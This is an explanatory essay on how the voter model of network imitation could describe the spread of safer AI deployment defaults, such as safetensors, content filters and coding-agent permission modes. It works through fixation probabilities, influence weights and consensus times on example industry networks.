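# The voter model and the spread of safer deployment defaults among AI developers

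## Safer defaults, the firms that set them, and the copying rule

The voter model is a simple mathematical model of imitation. Each member of a network holds one of two states, and every so often a randomly chosen member copies the state of a randomly chosen neighbour. Probabilists and physicists have studied the model since the 1970s because it isolates what copying can do by itself, when no member weighs up the options.

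The voter model bears on whether other companies follow when one starts shipping its AI models with a safer setting switched on, and whether it matters which company went first. No published study seems to have fitted the voter model to AI developers, so an answer has to start from the mathematics and then be checked against whatever records exist of how developers behave.

### Deployment defaults

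A deployment default is a setting that applies to an AI model or product in use unless someone changes it. A *safer default* is one that lowers the risk of harm.

The simplest case is safetensors, a file format for sharing an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Most shared weight files used to rely on pickle, a Python format that can carry instructions as well as numbers, so opening a model file could run code written by a stranger. Hugging Face, which runs a large site for sharing models, wrote safetensors as a replacement. A safetensors file has a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the data, followed by the raw numbers, and the format has no way to make the computer execute anything. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), it is now the default format for distributing models on the company's site.

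Microsoft and Google set different defaults for content filters, which are separate programs that check what users send to a model and what the model sends back. On its Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft turns filters on for nearly all models and blocks hateful, violent, sexual or self-harm content from medium severity upwards. Customers can change the thresholds, though in early 2025 they needed approval to switch the filters off, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. The adjustable filters for Google's Gemini models are off unless the customer turns them on, and Google's *Safety settings* gives "the model's inherent safety" as the reason. Protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, always stay on. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists the same "off" default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. If Google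 is right about its models, the filter setting alone is a poor guide to how safe the whole product is.

The third example is a coding agent, a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before every file write and shell command, and in March 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called that "a safe default". From August 14, new sessions for most subscribers instead passed actions to an automated classifier by default, which blocks those it flags as dangerous and lets the rest through. By November Anthropic had made this the default for interactive sessions on every plan. In May 2026 OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, ran inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine, with network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It asked the user before going beyond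 those limits, and OpenAI offered an automatic reviewer as an option.

Figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that asking a classifier is safer than asking a human first, even though the human check sounds safer. Users approved 97% of the prompts they saw. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap may well be smaller in ordinary use, since the testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic sells the product. Deciding which of two settings is safer takes evidence, and the answer can change as the technology does.

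Safer defaults matter largely because people don't routinely change their settings. Researchers at Columbia Business School pooled 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, and found that preselecting an option shifted choices by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average, a sizeable effect. *Users' Activity Logs* (2026) reports that most of its interviewees had kept the defaults on their Google accounts, including permissive ones that record activity. One explained: "I don't want to change anything and mess with the email." *SoK* (2024), a review of safe and secure defaults in software, adds that people may read a default as a hint about what is reasonable. Software developers also tend to keep the security features a provider gives them.

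Users don't always keep the default. By Anthropic's count, while asking first was still the default in Claude Code, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. People are more likely to override a default that interrupts them dozens of times a day than one they never notice.

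### Developers, integrators and the links between them

A *developer* is an organisation or person that trains, adapts or releases AI models. OpenAI is one, and so is a student who adapts an open model and posts the result. An *integrator* builds a product on someone else's model, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. Many firms are both. Developers and integrators each inherit some settings and choose others, and an integrator's choices become its users' defaults.

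In a network model, a link between two members means that one could take its setting from the other. Real firms have several relationships that might count:

- one firm watches another, for instance by reading its documentation;
- one buys a model or service from the other;
- staff move between them, or work for both;
- one adapts a model that the other released.

These relationships give very different networks. Any integrator can read Anthropic's documentation, but few have hired its engineers. So a claim about "the network of AI developers" means little unless the writer says which relationship the links represent.

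A member's *degree* is the number of links it has, and a member with very many links is a *hub*. Some links work in both directions, but a *directed link* works in only one. For example, a small integrator may study a lab's settings closely while the lab has never heard of the integrator. Directed networks therefore need two counts for each member. In *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks*, Avena, Capannoli and colleagues (2025) use out-degree for the number of links along which a member can copy others, and in-degree for the number along which others can copy it. A widely watched lab would have a high in-degree and perhaps a low out-degree.

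A network is *connected* if a path of links joins every pair of members. If the links are directed, a path must run each way between every pair, and mathematicians call such a network strongly connected.

### The copying rule

Let each member's *state* be 1 if it uses the safer default and 0 if it uses the older setting. The voter model then repeats two steps, here in the form that Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, give them:

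1. Pick a member at random, each with the same chance.
2. That member adopts the state of one of its neighbours, again picked at random.

Suppose the network has N members, and one of them has degree k, with m of its k neighbours in the opposite state. The chance that this member changes state in a given update is

(1/N) × (m/k),

that is, the chance of getting a turn times the chance of looking at a neighbour who disagrees. An integrator with four neighbours, one of which uses the safer default, adopts it on a quarter of its turns. With two such neighbours it adopts on half of them. Redner (2018), in *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, traces the model's exact solvability to this strict proportionality.

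One unit of time is N updates, so each member updates once per unit on average. The unit has no fixed length in calendar time. For firms, it could be a release cycle or the year between reviews of settings, and any forecast in months depends on that choice.

The order of the two steps also matters when members have different numbers of neighbours. Under the reverse order, called the push rule, the member picked first passes its state to a neighbour, which changes how much each member's adoption influences the outcome.

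On a finite connected network, copying always ends with every lab using the same default. From any mixed starting point, some sequence of picks would spread the safer default from neighbour to neighbour until every lab had it, and another would do the same for the older setting. Each sequence has some chance of happening, however small, so with unlimited time one of them eventually does. The process then stops because there is no other setting left to copy. The argument fails where copying runs only one way. For example, two labs that start with different settings and never copy anyone will keep those settings forever.

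The model is older than any of these applications. Peter Clifford and Aidan Sudbury described it in 1973 as a model of animals fighting over territory, according to *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014). Holley and Liggett (1975), in *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model*, worked out its long-run behaviour on infinite networks, where the two states can sometimes coexist indefinitely. Avena and colleagues point out that when every member is linked to every other, the voter model coincides with the Moran model from population genetics, which describes how a gene variant spreads through a population. Some of the voter model's vocabulary comes from that field, such as "fixation probability" for the chance that a state ends up everywhere.

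### What the rule assumes

Two lines of instructions leave out a great deal. Five assumptions matter most for AI developers, and each is open to test.

1. One neighbour is enough. A member switches after a single look at a single neighbour. Redner cites a social experiment by Centola in which people changed their behaviour only after several reinforcing signals, and a firm about to rewrite its model-loading code may also want more than one precedent.
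2. Merit does not count. Members copy a bad setting as readily as a good one, whatever it costs them. Anthropic, by contrast, reports several months of testing before it changed the default in Claude Code.
3. Anyone may switch back. A member that adopted the safer default yesterday can drop it today. That seems about right for a filter threshold, which takes a moment to change. It is less plausible for a file format once a firm has converted its stored models and built tools around it.
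4. The network stays fixed. No integrator changes supplier, and no firm enters the market or leaves it.
5. Nothing outside the network acts. There are no regulators, and no news report of a break-in prompts everyone to check their settings in the same week.

Redner acknowledges that the basic voter model has a fixed set of neighbours, no right or wrong opinion and no external influence, and reviews extensions that relax such assumptions. Redner warns that even these extensions have not been calibrated against real social data and might be seen as "instructive theoretical games". A result from the voter model therefore describes what pure copying would do. Whether firms do copy is a separate question, and three other processes can easily be mistaken for copying.

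Developers can inherit a safer default from a supplier. PyTorch is a software library that many developers use to build and load models. By default, its loading function used to let a pickle file run any code it contained. The project reversed that default in version 2.6, as mikaylagawarecki announced on its developer forum in *BC-Breaking Change*. Anyone who upgraded without having chosen a setting got the safer one. A thousand developers could change state this way in the same month without looking at one another's choices.

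Employees can also adopt a mode because someone else made it their default, without imitating anyone. Garner Health, a Claude Code customer, made the classifier mode the default for all 550 of its employees through centrally managed settings. Anthropic says that terminal sessions at organisations using its configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, instead start in the mode that asks first unless someone chooses otherwise.

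A company may also respond to a competitor's tighter filters by loosening its own, hoping to win customers who find the new filters annoying. The voter model can't represent this kind of rivalry, because observing a neighbour can only move a member towards that neighbour's state.

A rising count of adopters fits copying, inheritance from a supplier and legal compliance about equally well, so the count alone does little to distinguish them. The timing of adoption and the firms' positions in the network are more informative. Inherited changes arrive with a software version and reach only the supplier's customers. Changes required by law should cluster around a deadline, including among firms that have no contact with each other. If firms copy, those whose neighbours have already adopted should adopt sooner than otherwise similar firms whose neighbours have not. Even that pattern is suggestive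 at best, because linked firms often resemble each other to begin with.

### Four labs and 96 integrators

As a simple example, an imaginary industry has 100 members, of which 4 are labs (large developers) and 96 are integrators. Every lab is linked to every integrator, and there are no other links. A link means that two members watch each other, so either can copy the other. Each lab has degree 96 and each integrator has degree 4, which makes 384 links in all.

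Mathematicians call this shape a complete bipartite graph. Both Sood and colleagues and Redner use it as their first example of a network with unequal degrees, because a few lines of algebra solve it. It is a crude picture of the AI industry, since many integrators deal with a single lab and real labs watch each other closely. For example, Anthropic's August announcement included a test of its classifier mode against the matching feature in Codex. But the graph does keep the imbalance between the few members everyone watches and the many that hardly anyone watches.

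The imbalance appears in the first update. Suppose one lab adopts the safer default while the other 99 members use the older setting. The next member picked is an integrator with probability 96/100, and that integrator copies the adopting lab with probability 1/4, so the safer default gains a second user with probability 0.24. It loses its only user if the adopting lab is picked, because every member that lab could copy uses the older setting. This happens with probability 0.01, so a gain is 24 times as likely as a loss.

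If an integrator is instead the first to adopt the safer default, the default spreads only if the pick falls on one of the 4 labs and that lab looks at this integrator among the 96. The probability of this is 4/100 × 1/96, or about 0.0004. The chance that the integrator gives up the safer default is again 0.01, so a loss is now 24 times as likely as a gain.

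## Whose first adoption decides the outcome

A 24-to-1 advantage in the first update does not decide the outcome by itself, because the integrator that copies the adopting lab today may copy a different lab next month, and the adopting lab may switch back. The fixation probability, the chance that every member ends up with the safer default, is what matters. The easiest way to find it is to work backwards from the end of the process.

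### Tracing a setting back to its source

In an example network of four firms, A is linked to B, C and D, and the only other link is between B and C. A log of who copied whom has five entries, and the table shows whose original setting each firm is using after each one.

| Log entry | A uses | B uses | C uses | D uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A's | B's | C's | D's |
| 1. D copies A | A's | B's | C's | A's |
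| 2. B copies C | A's | C's | C's | A's |
| 3. A copies B | C's | C's | C's | A's |
| 4. C copies A | C's | C's | C's | A's |
| 5. D copies A | C's | C's | C's | C's |

All four firms end up with the setting that C had at the start. If C alone began with the safer default, all four now have it. If A alone began with it, D picked it up at entry 1, but A lost it at entry 3 and D lost it at entry 5.

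Reading the log from the bottom up gives the same answer. D took its final setting from A at entry 5. Entry 4 changed only C, so it doesn't affect D's trail. A had taken its setting from B at entry 3, and B had taken it from C at entry 2. Entry 1 changed only D, so the trail ends at C. C's own trail moves to A at entry 4, where it joins the trails of A and D. At entry 3 all three move to B and join B's trail, so all four end at C.

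In the voter model, each firm picks the neighbour it copies at random, and turns come at random times, so the log looks equally random read forwards or backwards. Each trail is therefore a random walk that steps at random times from its current firm to a random neighbour. Two walks that reach the same firm at the same point in the log stay together from then on, because they follow the same entries. Probabilists call these coalescing random walks, and use the term "duality" for their correspondence with the voter model. *Voter models on subcritical inhomogeneous random graphs* (Fernley and Ortgiese, 2019) draws the log as a diagram with a vertical line for each member of the network and an arrow for each copy. Settings travel up the diagram, and the walks retrace the same arrows on the way down.

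On a finite connected network, all the walks eventually merge, since some sequence of picks would bring any two together. Once a single walk remains, every member's setting comes from the same original member, so the whole network agrees. The network can also agree before the last merger if the remaining sources started with the same setting. On a network with separate pieces, walks in different pieces never meet, so Fernley and Ortgiese define agreement separately for each piece.

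The backward view also shows that members' chances simply add up. Masuda and Ohtsuki (2008), in *Evolutionary dynamics and fixation probabilities in directed networks*, imagine that every member starts with a different setting. Exactly one of those settings ends up everywhere, so the chance that it came from A or C is A's chance plus C's chance. With only two settings, if A and C are the members that start with the safer default, it ends up everywhere whenever the surviving source is A or C. (If all members start with the same setting there is nothing to decide.)

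Each member has an *influence weight*, the share of the final outcome that its starting state decides. The weights of all members sum to 1, and a group's fixation probability is the sum of its members' weights. Under pure copying, two labs therefore gain no extra influence by adopting together, and they lose none if they have the same customers.

### An average that copying leaves unchanged

When links work in both directions, the weights follow from the degrees, so simulating walks is unnecessary. Sood and colleagues prove this in a few lines.

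Write s_x for the state of member x (1 for the safer default, 0 for the older setting) and k_x for its degree. In one update, x gets the turn with probability 1/N and copies any given neighbour y with probability 1/k_x. The average change in s_x is therefore

(1/N) × Σ (s_y − s_x) / k_x,

where the sum runs over the neighbours y of x. Multiplying by k_x removes the division:

k_x × (average change in s_x) = (1/N) × Σ (s_y − s_x).

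Now add this up over all members. Every link appears twice, once as s_y − s_x and once as s_x − s_y, and the two terms cancel. So the sum of k_x s_x has an average change of zero. Dividing it by the sum of all degrees gives the degree-weighted share of adopters,

ω = Σ k_x s_x / Σ k_x,

which also keeps its average.

At the end, either everyone uses the safer default and ω is 1, or nobody does and ω is 0. If the safer default has fixation probability P, the average final value of ω is P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P. Because the average of ω never changes, P equals the value of ω at the start. Redner (2017), in *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks*, points out that this last step takes no calculation.

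We can check this with the four firms, A, B, C and D, whose degrees are 3, 2, 2 and 1. The degrees sum to 8, so A has a weight of 3/8, B and C have 1/4 each and D has 1/8. Suppose only A has adopted. In the next update, B and C each adopt with probability 1/8, D adopts with probability 1/4, and A drops the default with probability 1/4. The expected number of adopters rises by 1/4, because the others copy A more often than A copies them. If each firm is counted by its degree, the expected gain is 2/8 + 2/8 + 1/4 = 3/4 and the expected loss is 3 × 1/4 = 3/4, so the expected total does not change.

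The unweighted share of adopters can drift even when neither setting has an advantage. In *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*, Sood and Redner credit Suchecki, Eguíluz and San Miguel with noticing this first.

The average is taken over many repetitions of the same history, and ω moves up and down within any single one. If the first lab to adopt the safer default has a weight of 1/8, then out of a thousand runs of the industry's history, about 125 would end with every lab using that default and about 875 with none using it.

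For the imaginary industry of 4 labs and 96 integrators, the formula is very simple. The labs' degrees sum to 384 and so do the integrators', which gives the two groups equal weight:

fixation probability = ½ × (share of labs that have adopted + share of integrators that have adopted).

If all 4 labs adopt and no integrator does, the probability is 1/2. If only one lab adopts, it is 1/8, and if only one integrator adopts, it is 1/192.

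The formula works at any moment, not just at the start, and its result can differ greatly from the adoption rate. If 90 of the 96 integrators and none of the 4 labs use the safer default, adoption is 90%, but the chance that the safer default ends up everywhere is 47%. That chance is slightly higher, at 50%, when all 4 labs and no integrators use it, even though adoption is then only 4%.

Early growth can mislead in the same way. Sood and colleagues calculate how the average share of adopters in each group changes on a network of this shape. If the 4 labs adopt first, the average number of adopters under their equations reaches about 44 out of 100 after one unit of time. The average then levels off near 50, while each run of the model fluctuates until everyone or no one uses the safer default. The rise from 4% to 44% is therefore expected from the start, and the chance that everyone adopts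 remains one half.

### Hubs under copying and under pushing

In any connected network with two-way links, a single adopter's fixation probability is its degree divided by the sum of all degrees, so an adopter with twice as many links has twice the chance. This result depends heavily on whether the developer that does the choosing is the one that copies or the one that is copied.

Under the push rule, member y gets the turn with probability 1/N and passes its state to one of its k_y neighbours, chosen at random, so a given neighbour x takes on y's state with probability 1/(N k_y). Multiplying by k_x no longer makes the terms cancel, but dividing by k_x does, because both directions along a link then carry the same factor, 1/(k_x k_y). A single adopter's chance is therefore proportional to 1/k, which makes hubs the worst place to start.

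Sood and colleagues also describe a rule that picks a link at random and has a randomly chosen end copy the other. Since either end is equally likely to copy, the expected unweighted number of adopters stays constant, and a lone first adopter has a 1/N chance of spreading its choice to all N members, whichever member it is.

The fixation probabilities for the 100-member industry are as follows.

| First adopters | Copying | Random link | Pushing |
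|---|---|---|---|
| One integrator | 1/192 | 1/100 | about 1/96 |
| One lab | 1/8 | 1/100 | 1/2,308 |
| All 4 labs | 1/2 | 1/25 | 1/577 |

The gap between copying and pushing arises because a lab's setting is overwritten much more often under pushing. Under copying, each member reconsiders its own setting about once per unit of time, and in that time about 24 integrators copy any given lab. Under pushing, the 96 integrators each push their setting onto one of the 4 labs about once per unit of time, so they overwrite each lab's setting about 24 times, while the lab pushes its own setting only once.

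Copying seems to describe most of this industry better than the push rule does. A lab is unlikely to let its customers rewrite its defaults 24 times in one release cycle, although a large customer may sometimes persuade a supplier to change one. The push rule also models software updates poorly, because an update such as PyTorch's reaches many users at once, while a member under the push rule reaches one neighbour per turn.

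The extreme case of this inequality is a star network, in which n outer members are each linked only to a central hub. The hub's degree is n and the outer members' degrees also sum to n, so under copying the hub has a weight of 1/2 and each outer member has 1/(2n). A supplier linked to a thousand customers in this way has as much weight as all of them together. Under the push rule, the hub's weight is only 1/(n² + 1). With 100 outer members, the hub's chance is about one in ten thousand and each outer member's is about one in a hundred.

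The hub's weight is one half because the backward walk spends half its time there, always stepping from an outer member to the hub and from the hub to an outer member. A walk in the imaginary industry likewise alternates between labs and integrators, so the labs' combined weight is one half whatever the size of the two groups. Each lab's weight would still be 1/8 with 9,600 integrators instead of 96, but it would fall to 1/16 with 8 labs instead of 4.

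Two changes would make this network more realistic, and neither affects the numbers much as long as links stay two-way. Linking every lab to every other lab raises each lab's weight from 12.5% to 12.7%. If each integrator is also linked to only one lab, with 24 integrators per lab, the weight rises to 13.2%.

How often members review their settings matters more. Fernley and Ortgiese study a version of the model in which a member's rate of updating depends on its degree. The cancellation still works if each member is weighted by its degree divided by its rate of updating. If labs revisit their defaults ten times as often as integrators do, which seems plausible for companies that release software every week, each lab's weight drops from 1/8 to 1/44. A member that updates often soon replaces its initial setting, so its first adoption has less influence on the outcome.

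### Links that work in one direction

In all of these two-way examples, labs spend most or all of their turns copying integrators. A bank with a chatbot may well take its filter settings from a lab, but the lab is unlikely to pick a customer at random and adopt that customer's settings. One-way links stop labs from copying integrators, and they change the answer far more than the corrections above.

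The backward walk still works. It now steps from a member to one of the members that it copies, and a member's influence weight is the share of time that the walk spends there in the long run. Mathematicians call the full set of these shares the walk's stationary distribution. Write w_i for the weight of member i and c_j for the number of members that j copies. The weights then satisfy

w_i = Σ w_j / c_j,

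where the sum runs over the members j that copy i. Put simply, each follower passes on its own weight in equal parts to the members it copies. Masuda and Ohtsuki note that, apart from some technical adjustments, this is the formula for PageRank, the score that Google first used to rank web pages. A page ranks highly when other highly ranked pages link to it, and a lab carries weight when members with weight copy it.

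Counting followers is therefore no longer enough. *Conservation laws for voter-like models on directed networks* (Serrano, Klemm and colleagues, 2009) shows that a member's own link counts determine its weight in large networks where the links are otherwise random. Under copying, the weight is then roughly proportional to the number of followers. Masuda and Ohtsuki found that this approximation worked fairly well on networks they had wired at random, but deviated from the exact weights on a real email network with 9,079 members. The AI industry presumably resembles the email network more, since its links are far from random.

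#### Labs that copy only each other

Suppose the 96 integrators copy the 4 labs and the labs copy only one another, with each lab equally likely to be copied. A backward walk that starts at an integrator steps to a lab and then stays among the labs, spending a quarter of its time at each. So each lab has a weight of 1/4 and each integrator has a weight of zero.

If all 96 integrators adopt the safer default and no lab does, adoption starts at 96%, but the fixation probability is still zero. The integrators keep looking at labs and switching to the older setting, one by one, until none of them has the safer default. With two-way links, the same starting point gave even odds of fixation.

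A lab's customers don't add to its weight either. Suppose labs B, C and D copy only lab A, while A copies the other three at random. Then A has a weight of 1/2 and the others have 1/6 each, no matter which labs the integrators copy. A lab with few customers can have half the total weight if its rivals read its documentation closely and copy what they find. Labs do examine each other's safeguards to some extent, but they may not copy them.

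Customers surely have some influence on labs, if only through complaints. Suppose a lab copies a random integrator on a small fraction f of its turns and another lab on the rest. The integrators then have a joint weight of f/(1 + f). If f is 1/20, their joint weight is 1/21, or just under 5%, spread over 96 firms. If f is 1, labs copy only integrators and the joint weight is 1/2, as on the two-way network.

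#### Labs that copy nobody

To reach agreement, the network needs only a strongly connected core that every other member can reach by following links from copier to copied, not a path in both directions between every pair of members. Avena, Capannoli and colleagues (2023) use this condition in *Meeting, Coalescence and Consensus Time on Random Directed Graphs*. The labs that copy each other form such a core. So does a single lab that copies nobody, if everyone else copies it directly or through others. That lab has a weight of 1, and its setting is certain to spread to every other lab.

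With two or more such cores, the network may never reach agreement. Masuda and Kori (2010), in *Dynamics-based centrality for general directed networks*, show that a single adopter then has no chance of converting the whole network. An adopter outside the cores eventually returns to the old setting. An adopter inside one core may convert that core, but the others keep the old setting forever. Masuda and Kori use a rule that picks links at random, but the argument also applies to copying because it depends only on who can reach whom.

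Suppose that none of the 4 labs copies anybody, and that one of them adopts the safer default. Each time an integrator copies, it picks one of the 4 labs with equal chance. In the long run, each integrator uses the safer default a quarter of the time, whenever it last copied the adopting lab. On average, 24 integrators use it at any moment, though which ones do keeps changing. With the lab itself, that makes 25 of the 100 members.

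Each lab's number is 1/4 whether the labs copy or ignore each other, but the outcomes differ. If the labs copy each other, one lab's adoption gives a 1/4 chance that every user ends up with the safer default and a 3/4 chance that none do. If they ignore each other, the safer default reaches a steady average of 25% of users and has no chance of reaching everyone. A regulator worried about the least protected users might prefer the 1/4 chance of protecting everyone, while one who wants some protection for certain would prefer the steady share.

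A lab's market share had no effect on the long-run outcome when labs copied one another, but it matters a great deal when they ignore each other. If each integrator copies only one lab and the adopting lab has 60 of the 96 integrators, the safer default settles at 61 of the 100 members.

Isolated sources of this kind are common in network data. Masuda and Kori examined an online social network of students at the University of California, Irvine. Of the 1,893 members in its main connected piece, 103 had links to others but received none. If the links carried settings from sender to receiver, each of the 103 would keep its original setting permanently. Serrano and colleagues compare such members to zealots, the voter-model term for fixed adopters, though zealots never change state even when they have neighbours to copy, and these members have none.

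### Choosing the first adopters

A safety organisation with a limited budget might want to know which firms to persuade first. Even-Dar and Shapira, in *A Note on Maximizing the Spread of Influence in Social Networks*, answer this for the voter model. They assign each member of the network a cost to persuade, fix a budget and a target date, and look for the first adopters that maximise the expected number of adopters on that date. If every member costs the same and the date is far enough away, the best choice is the members with the highest degrees. This choice also maximises the probability that every member ends up with the safer default.

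The problem is easy because a group's influence is the sum of its members' influence weights. The organisation can score each member separately and go down the ranking until the money runs out. In models where a member adopts only after several neighbours have, the value of one adopter depends on who the others are, and finding the best group becomes computationally hard.

If some developers cost more to persuade than others, the organisation faces a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a limited space. Even-Dar and Shapira point to fast methods that come as close to the best answer as one likes. In the imaginary two-way industry, a lab has 24 times the weight of an integrator. If persuading one lab costs as much as persuading 30 integrators, the organisation should choose the integrators, because they give a fixation probability of 15.6%, compared with 12.5%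 for the lab.

A nearer target date can change the ranking. Over a single round of copying, a first adopter's influence depends on how many neighbours are likely to look at it next. If a lab has 20 customers who each compare 10 suppliers, on average 2 of them copy it in the next round. A smaller lab whose 5 customers have no other supplier gains all 5. The smaller lab is therefore the better first adopter for a near target date, even though the larger lab is better in the long run.

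*Effects of Time Horizons on Influence Maximization in the Voter Dynamics* (2018) reports a similar pattern for a version of the model in which outside controllers influence chosen members. The best targets in the long run were always the members with the highest degrees, but members of intermediate degree could be better targets over intermediate periods.

Even-Dar and Shapira's proof about the long run covers any network of n members after n⁵ rounds, which is ten billion rounds for 100 members. They chose that figure to be safe, and they say far fewer rounds are enough on networks where random walks spread out quickly. The imaginary industry is one of those networks, since its averages settle within a few units of time.

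Their other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The organisation has to know the whole network, every link has to work in both directions, and members must be equally likely to copy any of their neighbours. Neither setting may have an advantage over the other, and the first adopters are as free as anyone else to switch back. Members all update at the same moment, though Even-Dar and Shapira say that their results extend to members who update one at a time. Each member may also copy itself and so keep its current setting. Without this self-copying, if all the labs and none of the integrators had adopted, the two groups would swap settings in every round forever.

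For AI developers, two-way links are probably the least realistic of these assumptions. If integrators copy labs and labs copy only each other, degree is the wrong measure of a lab's influence, because it counts integrators, who have no effect on the long-run outcome. The organisation should then approach the lab that other labs copy, or persuade a lab that copies nobody to adopt the safer default from the start.

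Integrators can still matter for a while before their influence fades. To rank such members, Masuda and Kori let each backward walk stop at a constant rate and recorded where it stopped. When the rate is low, the walks run long and nearly all the weight goes to members that copy nobody, but a higher rate stops the walks after a step or two and gives more weight to a member's immediate followers. On a random one-way network of 100 members, the top three for long walks and the top three for short walks had no members in common. An organisation that needs results within a year could therefore pick different firms from one that can wait.

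Even on a two-way network, starting with hubs can be the wrong choice if members make mistakes when they copy each other. In *Transmission errors and influence maximization in the voter model*, Brede, Restocchi and Stein find that hubs are the right targets when errors are rare, but members with few connections are better when errors are frequent. Firms could easily make such errors, for example by copying a lab's published filter threshold but missing a second safeguard the lab never described.

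*Invasion Dynamics in the Biased Voter Process* (2022) compares several rules of thumb for picking first adopters when the new state is neutral or has an advantage. The tests used four real networks, with 5% of members as first adopters. Almost any rule did well on the Wikipedia and political blog networks, but results varied much more on the network of a worm's nervous system. PageRank was the most consistent rule across all four.

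## How network structure sets the time to agreement

Influence weights give the chance that the safer default ends up everywhere, but not how long that takes. The consensus time is the time until every firm has the same setting, whether or not it is the safer one. It depends on the shape of the network and can differ by a factor of ten or more between two networks with the same number of firms.

Times here are in rounds, and a round is N updates.

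### When everyone watches everyone

In a fully connected network, every member is linked to every other. Suppose a share ρ of the members has adopted the safer default. The next update adds an adopter if the member picked is a non-adopter who then copies an adopter, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ. The probability of losing an adopter is the same. The number of adopters is therefore as likely to rise by one as to fall by one at each update, until either none or all N members are adopters.

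Fair games take a long time to finish. After n steps the winnings have typically moved by only about √n, so covering a distance of around N takes about N² updates, or N rounds. To find the exact figure, Sood and colleagues write the average remaining time T(ρ) as the time for one update plus the average remaining time from wherever that update leads. For large N this becomes

(ρ(1 − ρ)/N) × T″(ρ) = −1,

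where T″ is the second derivative of T. Since no time remains when ρ is 0 or 1, the solution is

T(ρ) = N × [ρ ln(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) ln(1/(1 − ρ))].

From an even split, the average time to agreement is N ln 2 rounds, or about 69 rounds for 100 firms. If each firm reviews its settings once a quarter, that is about 17 years.

Starting from a single adopter, the same formula gives an average of 5.6 rounds to agreement. The average is low because the safer default dies out in 99 runs out of 100, after 4.7 rounds on average. In the remaining run, it spreads to all 100 firms, which takes about 100 rounds. In larger networks, dying out takes about ln N rounds and spreading to all N firms takes about N.

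Quick consensus therefore does not imply quick adoption of the safer default. If one firm tries a safer default and the industry is unanimous again a few rounds later, every firm is almost certainly using the old one.

### Hubs shrink the effective population

When degrees are unequal, agreement comes in two stages. Assuming that the degrees of neighbours are unrelated, Sood and colleagues show that the share of adopters among members of any given degree first moves towards ω, the degree-weighted share of adopters, within about one round. Then ω moves at random until it reaches 0 or 1, which takes up nearly all the time. In a simulated network of 200,000 members, the first stage lasted 1.78 rounds and agreement came after 1,742.

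The speed of the wandering follows from the size of its steps. Write μ₁ for the mean degree and μ₂ for the mean squared degree. When a member of degree k switches, ω changes by k/(Nμ₁). Random steps accumulate through their squares, and the mean square of these steps is μ₂/(N²μ₁²), compared with 1/N² in a fully connected network. So ω wanders μ₂/μ₁² times as fast, just as it would in a fully connected population of

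N_eff = N × μ₁²/μ₂

members. This is the effective population size. To get the consensus time, put N_eff in place of N and ω in place of ρ in the formula for T.

You can get the same number by squaring each member's influence weight, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Economists use this calculation to turn market shares into an effective number of competitors. A network in which a few hubs hold most of the influence behaves like a small population.

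In the imaginary industry of 4 labs and 96 integrators, with two-way links, the mean degree is 7.68 and the mean squared degree is 384. The effective population size is therefore 15.36 instead of 100, and the average time to agreement from an even split falls from about 69 rounds to about 11. With quarterly reviews, that is less than three years instead of 17. The 11-round estimate is approximate because the formula treats the share of labs that have adopted as changing smoothly, but with only four labs it changes in steps of 25 percentage points.

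The backward walks allow a partial check without approximation. In a fully connected network of 100 firms, the trails of two firms take 49.5 rounds on average to meet. In the imaginary industry, the trails of two integrators take 7.68 rounds on average, exactly half of 15.36.

Hubs also shorten the time it takes for the safer default to die out. If one lab adopts first, ω starts at 1/8. The safer default then dies out seven times out of eight, after roughly 5 rounds according to the formulas, and otherwise reaches everyone after roughly 14. A safety organisation that wants to support the first adopter therefore has less time to act than it would in a network without hubs.

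Two changes to the copying rule slow this industry down:

- If labs revisit their settings ten times as often as integrators do, the trails of two integrators take 17.4 rounds to meet, more than twice as long as before. Two integrators that copy the same lab at different times are then more likely to come away with different settings.
- Under the push rule, the same two trails take about 1,110 rounds. The labs get only four turns per round between them and convert at most one integrator per turn.

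### How the time grows with the network

Many models of large networks use a power law, in which the share of members with degree k is proportional to k^(−ν). A smaller exponent ν means larger hubs. When ν is above 3, the mean squared degree stays bounded as the network grows, so hubs change the consensus time only by a constant factor. When ν is below 3, the largest hubs dominate the mean squared degree, and the effective population becomes much smaller than N as the network grows.

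The table gives the growth rates that Sood and colleagues derive for power-law networks and the known results for lattices, where members copy only those next to them. The last column shows how much longer agreement takes when a network grows from a thousand members to a million.

| Network | Consensus time grows as | Thousand to million members |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, ν above 3 | N | × 1,000 |
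| Power law, ν = 3 | N/ln N | × 500 |
| Power law, ν between 2 and 3 | N^(2(ν−2)/(ν−1)) | × 100 at ν = 2.5 |
| Power law, ν = 2 | (ln N)² | × 4 |
| Power law, ν below 2 | bounded | no growth |
| Lattice, one dimension | N² | × 1,000,000 |
| Lattice, two dimensions | N ln N | × 2,000 |
| Lattice, three or more dimensions | N | × 1,000 |

Agreement is slow in one dimension because a default can spread only from neighbour to neighbour. If 100 firms stood in a ring and each watched only the two beside it, the trails of two firms on opposite sides would take 1,250 rounds to meet on average.

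"Bounded" can't be quite right for very large networks, because every member that starts with the losing setting needs at least one turn, and the last of them gets its first turn only after about ln N rounds.

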